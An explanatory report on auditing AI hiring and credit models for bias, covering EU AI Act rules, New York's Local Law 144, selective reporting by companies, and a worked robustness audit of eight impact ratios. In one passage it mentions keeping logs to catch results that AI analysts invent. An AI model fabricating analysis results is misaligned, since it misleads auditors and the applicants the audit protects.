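The 2026 changes also add an article that lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it. The article extends to companies that use high-risk systems and to makers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to test for bias. Companies must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These safeguards protect privacy, but they may prevent an outside auditor from repeating the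 analysis with different groups or a different treatment of missing records.

### European standards

European standards bodies are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the relevant duties. The later deadlines are meant to give the standards committee time to finish.

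Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, write that such standards are difficult to write because they have to be general enough to compare different systems but specific enough to suit each system's use. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission defined accuracy as a system's ability to do its intended task, and warned against confusing this with the share of correct predictions. A standard could still leave the choice of disparity metric to the provider. Naming one would make European audits easier to compare, but would require choosing between goals that can conflict, such as equal error rates and equal predictive value.

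### Reporting disagreement between models

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers use model multiplicity to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy. A provider would train a set of models about as accurate as the one it plans to sell, and let its customers see how often those models disagree about each person. If *n*₁ models give a person a positive prediction and *n*₀ a negative one, then

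conflict ratio = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀)

The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. An employer could send applicants with high ratios to a human reviewer. The provider would summarise a whole dataset by reporting the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level.

To build the set, Frohnapfel and colleagues varied both the model's settings and its training data. They tested how much the training data mattered by using artificial records, half of which had outcomes that no model could predict better than a coin toss. Thousands of models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed about these records, which made the predictions look more reliable than they were. Training only 200 models on resampled data revealed much more of the disagreement.

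A small set of models can also show nearly as much disagreement as the complete set. For simple decision trees on the COMPAS records, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, and the complete set of more than two million disagreed about 52%. Both shares include anyone for whom even one model's prediction differed from the rest, so many of these people had low conflict ratios.

The result depends on which models count as equally good. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. On one employment dataset, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so a model that was right only 67.6% of the time could also be accepted. A provider could reasonably object that it would never have sold such a model.

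The legal argument is also open to dispute. Frohnapfel and colleagues stress that the Act requires information about accuracy for "specific persons", but the full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for each group are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that asking customers to use them goes beyond the Act's current requirements.

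Under their proposal, customers would still learn whose predictions depend on which model the provider happened to choose, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. The proposal would not show them how much the gap between groups depends on that choice, although a provider that had already trained the models could calculate the gap for each one with little extra work.

### The incentive to publish a favourable result

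An employer covered by Local Law 144 decides whether its tool falls under the law, hires the auditor and supplies much of the data. It also has a strong reason to avoid a bad result, because a published audit could become evidence in a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how researchers checked 267 employers and found only 14 audit reports. They inferred that employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold unfavourable ones, since a lawyer might advise that ignoring the law was less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

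That inference is plausible but hard to test, because nobody outside the companies can count the audits they withheld. Some employers may have had no tool that the law covers, or may have decided theirs was exempt because a person makes the final decision. Employers have so much discretion that a missing audit does not prove a violation, which is the problem *Null Compliance* takes its title from. That discretion also makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring tools in general, even if every ratio is correct.

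Selection can also happen before the audit. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn of discrimination-hacking, or "D-hacking", in which a company reports a reduction in disparity that does not hold on new data. Gerchick and colleagues compare it to searching for a statistically significant result. The search on German Credit data described earlier had this problem, since the models with the smallest measured gaps were hardly fairer than the average model when tested on new people.

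This can happen even if the company's staff sincerely believe they have found a fairer model and the published figure is correct for the records they used. A gap of 2 points from the only model a company tested is better evidence than the same gap from the best of a hundred models tested on the same records. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from either the New York summary or an ordinary disparity metric.

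### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules can limit this kind of selection. An auditor who must use the median cannot search for a cutoff that makes the gap disappear, and an employer that must report results by race and sex combined cannot hide a low rate for Black women by pooling them with Black men. If everyone must use the same calculation, a company also cannot defend a bad result by switching to a more favorable metric.

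Such rules are easy to follow and to check. The New York calculation needs only counts and division, so a small employer can do it and a journalist can repeat it. Because the audits shared a formula and categories, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset. If each auditor had chosen a different metric and different groups, they could have compared very little.

A simple calculation can still mislead consistently. A vendor could equalise scoring rates at the median while leaving a large gap among the top 10% of applicants, and every audit would look good. The median is a bad cutoff for an employer that interviews only a few people, even if every auditor uses it.

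New York also left open some of the most important choices. It fixed the formula but gave employers considerable freedom over which records to use, including the period they cover and whether to pool them with other employers' records. Requiring one convention for the comparison group would take almost no effort and would prevent many of the disagreements in the published audits. Requiring one cutoff for every employer is harder to justify, because employers make their decisions at different points on the scale.

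## How to carry out a robustness audit

New York's rule fixes some of an auditor's choices and leaves the others open. In a robustness audit, the auditor first states the claim, then identifies which open choices could affect it, removes the options that the facts rule out, and publishes the remaining options before calculating any results. The hiring example, in which an invented company's model screened 1,000 applicants, illustrates these steps.

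### Stating the claim

The claim "our screening model is fair" is too vague to audit. A company could instead claim that its current model selected minority applicants at least 80% as often as majority applicants between January and June. This claim specifies a model, a period, a metric and a criterion. It also implies an estimand, the ratio of selection rates among all applicants, with nothing held constant. If the company updated the model during those months, the claim must also specify which versions it covers. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) says auditors should report the full history of updates and the fixed version they used for comparison.

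"Minority applicants" could still mean group B as a whole or each of its subgroups, B1 and B2. The auditor should ask the company which it meant. If the company has no answer, or gives one only after seeing the numbers, the auditor should keep both readings.

### Finding the undocumented choices

Builders make some choices deliberately, such as which type of model to train. Simson and colleagues point out that builders make other choices without considering any alternative, such as taking the logarithm of income because that is common practice. Builders may not notice some choices at all, such as moving the cutoff after deployment to fit a budget. Interviews will mostly reveal the deliberate choices. To find the rest, the auditor has to read the code for filters that drop rows, default settings and lines that merge small categories, and then check the logs to see what the code did.

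A simple check is to count the people in each group before and after every step. In the hiring example, the counts would reveal the 60 incomplete records, 40 from B1 and 20 from B2. Suppose the company's recruiters say that these applicants lost interest, but the logs show that the software rejected each of them seconds after they submitted the form, because a field was blank. Reanalyzing the selection data could not have shown whether the applicants withdrew or were rejected.

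Bertran and colleagues suggest another way to find gaps in a plan, which is to have many AI analysts follow the same published specification. If their results differ, the plan probably leaves something unspecified. The auditor needs to keep the full logs to catch any results the AI analysts invented.

### Sorting the choices

The auditor then sorts the choices by what could settle them.

| Kind of choice | What the auditor does | Example from the hiring case |
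|---|---|---|
| Deployment fact | fixes it at the value the company uses | the cutoff |
| Invalid option | removes it and explains why | dropping people the software rejected |
| Arbitrary alternative | runs every option | dating an application by when it arrived or when the model scored it |
| Value judgement | reports each option separately and says who should decide | comparing B as a whole, or B1 and B2 |

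If two arbitrary alternatives give different results, the difference is a form of measurement error, and a range summarises it well. A range is less suitable when the choice between alternatives is a value judgement, because each option measures something different. An auditor who reported only that the ratio lies "between 0.70 and 0.82" would hide that the lower number describes B2.

The auditor can move a choice to a different row after learning more. For example, keeping and dropping the 60 records were both defensible until someone read the logs.

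### Declaring the set before seeing results

The auditor next publishes the list of options with a reason for each, along with the criterion and the rule for reaching a verdict. To avoid being influenced by the results, the auditor can write this list using a copy of the records that omits the column showing whom the model selected but still shows group sizes and missing fields. If the auditor has already seen some results, perhaps because the company published them, the auditor should disclose this in the same document. The auditor can add options later but should label them as additions.

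Zhang and Chu want the auditor, not the audited company, to declare the set, because a company could otherwise choose the computing setup under which it passes. They call this "contract shopping". A company could choose groups, dates and cutoffs in the same way.

Some metrics involve choices of their own. Audits of individual fairness check whether similar people receive similar predictions, often by comparing each person with a group of the most similar people in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small changes to the records can alter who is in that group, and so change the audit's result even if every prediction stays the same. If no record moves by more than a distance ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. A person's comparison group therefore cannot change if everyone outside it is more than 4ε further from that person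 than its furthest member is. An auditor who plans to round or rescale variables can check this condition for each person.

### Eight impact ratios

To see what the sorting achieves, suppose an auditor skips it. The company used a lenient cutoff but also considered a stricter one. At the stricter cutoff, the model would have selected 150 of the 600 people in A, 66 of the 300 in B1 and 12 of the 100 in B2. The people with incomplete records fail both cutoffs. Two cutoffs, two groupings and two treatments of incomplete records give eight specifications. The table shows the lowest impact ratio for each.

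| Cutoff | Groups compared with A | Incomplete records | Lowest selection rate | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | B | kept | 164 / 400 = 41.0% | 0.82 | passes |
| Lenient | B1 and B2 | kept | 35 / 100 = 35.0% | 0.70 | fails |
| Lenient | B | dropped | 164 / 340 = 48.2% | 0.96 | passes |
| Lenient | B1 and B2 | dropped | 35 / 80 = 43.8% | 0.88 | passes |
| Strict | B | kept | 78 / 400 = 19.5% | 0.78 | fails |
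| Strict | B1 and B2 | kept | 12 / 100 = 12.0% | 0.48 | fails |
| Strict | B | dropped | 78 / 340 = 22.9% | 0.92 | passes |
| Strict | B1 and B2 | dropped | 12 / 80 = 15.0% | 0.59 | fails |

In the last row, dropping incomplete records raises B1's selection rate to 66 / 260, or 25.4%. That is slightly above A's 25%, so the auditor now compares B2 with B1.

The model passes under four specifications and fails under the other four. It fails whenever the auditor makes at least two of the three less favourable choices, which are the strict cutoff, separate subgroups and keeping the incomplete records. Changing any one choice while keeping the other two fixed reverses the verdict in two of the four comparisons. The grouping changes the ratio most, by 0.21 on average, compared with about 0.15 for the cutoff and 0.14 for the incomplete records, but it reverses the verdict no more often. The auditor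 should therefore report both how much each choice changes the ratio and when it reverses the verdict.

Sorting the choices removes most of this disagreement. The company used the lenient cutoff, so the four strict rows describe decisions it never made. Dropping the incomplete records would delete people the software rejected, which rules out two more rows. The remaining ratios are 0.82 for B as a whole and 0.70 for B2. Half the specifications still pass, but the verdict now depends only on whether B2 should be compared separately.

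The rows with stricter cutoffs are still useful as a forecast. If the company plans to raise its cutoff, the auditor can warn that the ratio for B2 would fall to 0.48.

### Adding sampling intervals and reruns

The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.71 to 0.95 for B and 0.53 to 0.93 for B2. Both contain 0.8, so sampling error alone makes it unclear whether either underlying ratio meets the criterion. Neither contains 1, the ratio for equal selection rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

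When two 95% intervals are computed separately, the confidence that both contain the true ratios can be below 95%, a problem that *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* also raises. The auditor can correct for this by using a 97.5% interval for each ratio. The wider intervals are 0.70 to 0.96 and 0.51 to 0.96, and both still exclude 1.

The right kind of rerun depends on the claim. The company's claim is about decisions it has already made, so the auditor should score the same applicants again with the company's own software and check that the decisions match. To test a claim about future versions, the auditor should retrain the model several times with different seeds. Suppose five retrained versions each select 300 people from A but between 31 and 44 of the 100 people in B2. The ratio for B2 would then range from 0.62 to 0.88, so some versions would pass and others would fail.

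The auditor should report that range separately from the sampling interval. Before calling any result reassuring, the auditor can also plant a disparity of known size, as in the language-model audits, and check that the analysis detects it.

### Turning the results into a verdict

The company's verdict depends on the rule for combining specifications.

| Rule | All eight specifications | The two that remain |
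|---|---|---|
| Every specification must pass | fail | fail |
| At least 75% must pass | fail | fail |
| At least half must pass | pass | pass |
| The worst ratio must be at least 0.8 | fail, at 0.48 | fail, at 0.70 |
| Inconclusive if specifications disagree | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Requiring every specification to pass prevents a company from relying on one convenient analysis. However, one badly chosen option can cause a sound system to fail, so this rule works only after the options have been carefully sorted. The worst-case rule gives the same verdict as this one when all specifications share one criterion, but it also shows how large the disparity might be and for whom.

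A required share of passes is the weakest of these rules. No principle favours 75% over 50%, and a padded list changes the share.

Auditors can honestly report an inconclusive verdict when valid specifications disagree, but readers need to know why they disagree. More data would narrow the intervals without bringing the ratios for B and B2 together. If selection rates stayed the same, the interval for B2 would fall entirely below 0.8 with about 4,400 applicants, but it would take about 33,000 for the interval for B to be entirely above 0.8.

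A reasonable rule for the hiring company is to report a pass if the intervals for all valid specifications lie entirely above 0.8, a fail if any interval lies entirely below 0.8, and an inconclusive result otherwise. The audit is inconclusive under that rule. The auditor should still report that B2's observed ratio of 0.70 is below the four-fifths threshold, because the federal rule of thumb uses the observed ratio, not an interval. A regulator could reasonably treat that ratio as a reason to investigate.

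### Disclosure fields and a stability protocol

Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose when some demographic data is missing. Tomar designed them for audits that compare several ways of reducing bias and recommend one.

- **What the auditor compared:** all the candidate methods, the rule for choosing between them, and any candidates that make identical predictions.
- **How to judge the result:** how often it changes with a new seed, how many people's demographic labels are available, and whether some groups have more missing labels than others.
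- **Who is worse off:** gaps for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the identity of that group changes.

One of Tomar's results shows why the rule for choosing a method matters. Setting a separate cutoff for each group often narrowed a gap by race or by sex. In 94.2% of those cases, it also widened a gap between combinations of race and sex or reduced accuracy for the worst-served combination. But only 1.7% of the cases met the audit's limit on lost accuracy, so an auditor would have rejected nearly all of them. Among the cases that met the limit, 61.7% had at least one of those side effects, not clearly different from the 55.0% for ordinary models retrained with a new seed. Across all the cases, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points for both the population and the worst-served combination, so the method narrowed gaps largely by making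 the model worse for everyone.

New York's rule roughly covers three of the nine items: unknown demographics, combinations of race and sex, and small groups left out. Tomar knows of no standard that covers identical candidates, changes across seeds, or changes in which group is worst off. Tomar estimates that checking for seed effects takes one extra run. That may be enough when an auditor can pool hundreds of comparisons, but for a single system, one rerun shows only whether the result changed once.

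Zhang and Chu propose a protocol for checking whether a verdict depends on hardware and arithmetic:

1. Declare the computing setups to test, the groups, the statistical tests and the claim.
2. Check that each run used the declared settings.
3. Score the same people twice under every setup.
4. Count the decisions that changed and record the lowest and highest value of each metric. They call this range the stability interval.
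5. Classify each verdict by whether it depends on the setup and, separately, by whether the sampling interval leaves it open.
6. If a verdict depends on the setup, audit the one the company uses or restrict which setups it may use.

The protocol is demanding. None of the records in Zhang and Chu's own study meets it, because they all omit the version of the software library that did the arithmetic. When a company rents a model from a provider, the auditor may be unable to check the settings at all.

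Most of these steps would also work for other choices. An auditor could vary the rules for counting applicants instead of the computing setups, and still declare the options first, record the range of results and keep that range separate from sampling error. The protocol is less useful for deciding which options belong on the list.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Common practice is a poor guide to which options are reasonable. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data. In 53 of them, the researchers reduced race to two groups by dropping or merging the others.

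One study asked members of the public how to build and evaluate a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. Visitors to a music website played a game in which they guessed whether songs were AI-generated, then answered questions about the model. The questions covered eight decisions, which together allowed 16,352 models and 48 ways to evaluate each. The researchers analysed 534 sessions. For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they did not understand it, although many skipped questions.

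About half the participants chose the same combination of racial groups for the training data, out of 511 possible combinations. The researchers adopted the most popular way to evaluate the model, which was to use the whole population, keep every racial group and compare them all separately. But participants split almost evenly on whether to compare groups by the share of insured people the model identified or by the share of its positive predictions that were correct, so the researchers reported both.

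A popular option can still be a bad one. For example, the participants' second most popular choice of training data was to include only white people. Participants were also more likely to include a group if they belonged to it, so the result depends partly on who takes part. These participants came from many countries and answered questions about a hypothetical system that would not affect them.

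| | Tomar | Zhang and Chu | Simson, Draxler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | help readers interpret published rates | test whether verdicts survive a change of computing setup | narrow the options using public views |
| Who sets the options | the auditor | the auditor | researchers draft them and the public chooses |
| Most useful for | rerun baselines and effects on small groups | declaring a set and reporting a range | value judgements |
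| Does not settle | which options are valid | which groups or records to use | facts about the deployed system |

Public votes are useful for deciding whether B2 deserves its own comparison, especially if applicants from B1 and B2 take part. They cannot establish what cutoff the company used or whether the 60 people withdrew. The auditor has to make any comparison the law requires, whatever participants prefer.

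The company should also have a chance to respond. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety audits of leading AI developers, recommends letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The hiring company could show that the auditor had misread its logs, but it could not veto the comparison for B2.

### What access the auditor needs

The auditor's access limits which choices the audit can test.

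| Access | What the auditor can vary | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and group labels | groups and selection-rate metrics | effects of other cutoffs |
| Scores, full records and true outcomes | cutoffs, error rates and the treatment of incomplete records | whether another model would have a smaller gap |
| Code, training data and the ability to retrain | design decisions and seeds | anything the company never recorded |

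An outside auditor may have to submit records to the model one at a time. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested how many records this takes when the largest acceptable gap is 5 percentage points. After each answer, their method compares how well two explanations fit the data so far:

evidence of a violation = (best fit with a gap above 5 points) / (best fit with a gap of 5 points or less)

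"Fit" here means the probability of the observed decisions. The auditor rejects the model if the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it if the ratio falls to about 0.21. If the ratio reaches neither threshold within 4,000 records, or before the records run out, the result is inconclusive. The researchers treat these thresholds as working rules that do not guarantee exact error rates.

In Californian income data, one model's selection rates for men and women differed by 9.2 points. The audit needed an average of 2,349 records when the auditor saw only decisions, but 708 with the model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities. However, the logit test compares the groups' average logits, which can be equal even when selection rates differ.

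In two harder cases, UCI Adult models with gaps in true positive rates of 7.5 and 8.2 points, 80% and 70% of the decision-only audits were inconclusive, and access to scores or logits did not solve the problem. The conclusive decision-only audits of these models were all correct, but they were a minority. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends reporting errors both among all audits and among conclusive ones, which would let readers see how few audits were conclusive. Testing all 3,362 available records gave the right answer every time, but only because the researchers had used those same records to define the right answer.

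Privacy rules can also limit access to data. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that reliable audits are possible with strong privacy protection if auditors accept less detailed data, such as group totals with random noise added. It also notes that independent auditors struggle to get enough data for even basic comparisons of selection rates. If the auditor receives only totals for B, they cannot later separate subgroups B1 and B2, so they have to declare the groups before the company prepares the data.

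### What it costs

Simson and colleagues describe four levels of effort. An auditor can list the choices and consider alternatives, rescore a finished model under different evaluation decisions, train a sample of the possible models, or train them all. The first two need little computing. Anyone with the counts could calculate the eight hiring ratios in a spreadsheet.

Repeated scoring is also cheap for small models. Zhang and Chu measured a cost of $42.49 per million decisions for a language model with 4 billion parameters, using standard 32-bit arithmetic on a rented chip. At that rate, scoring 1,000 applicants costs about four cents. The faster TF32 mode reduced the cost to $9.81 per million. A model with 24 billion parameters needed nearly ten times as much processor time as the smaller one did with 32-bit arithmetic, which comes to about $400 per million decisions at the same rental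 price. Retraining a large model many times could cost far more, so an auditor might have to settle for a few seeds and a narrower claim.

These figures leave out the time people spend interviewing staff, reading code and arguing over options, which is likely to be most of the work for a small system. AI analysts can do some of it. Bertran and colleagues limited each of their AI analysts to an hour. To discourage selective reporting, they want anyone who publishes AI-generated analyses to disclose the prompts and report the full spread of results.

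### Objections

All eight ratios are below 1, and sorting the choices narrows their range from 0.48 to 0.96 down to 0.70 to 0.82. A company might still use the wider range as an excuse to argue that nobody knows whether the disparity is real. Zhang and Chu anticipate that someone might dismiss a real disparity as noise, and they answer that a range that stays on one side of the criterion gives no reason to doubt the verdict.

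The excuse is more plausible when the range includes values on both sides of the criterion, as it does here. A regulator can make the excuse less useful by refusing to treat an inconclusive audit as a pass. The company might then have to collect more data, or explain why it needs a procedure that selects 35% of B2 and 50% of A.

Either side can also add options to the list to favor its case. A defender can add harmless variations that all pass, which raises the share of passes but does not affect the worst case. An opponent can add very small groups, which are harder to defend against under the worst-case rule. Suppose a model gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and an auditor compares ten separate groups of 20 people with a large group selected at exactly that rate. At least one of the ten selection-rate ratios will fall below 0.8 about 76% of the time by chance alone. Auditors therefore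 need to declare a minimum group size, show an uncertainty interval for every group and publish a reason for each option.

A claim about past decisions depends only on the deployed model, which both the 0.82 and the 0.70 describe. Other models matter only for judging whether the company could have avoided the gap and whether the gap will persist.

Zhang and Chu would reopen the audit if the company moved its model to a new chip or updated its software. They would keep the old verdict only if rescoring the same records reproduced it. If retrained versions of the model differed as much as the five imagined above, a regulator would have good reason to require a new audit after each retraining.
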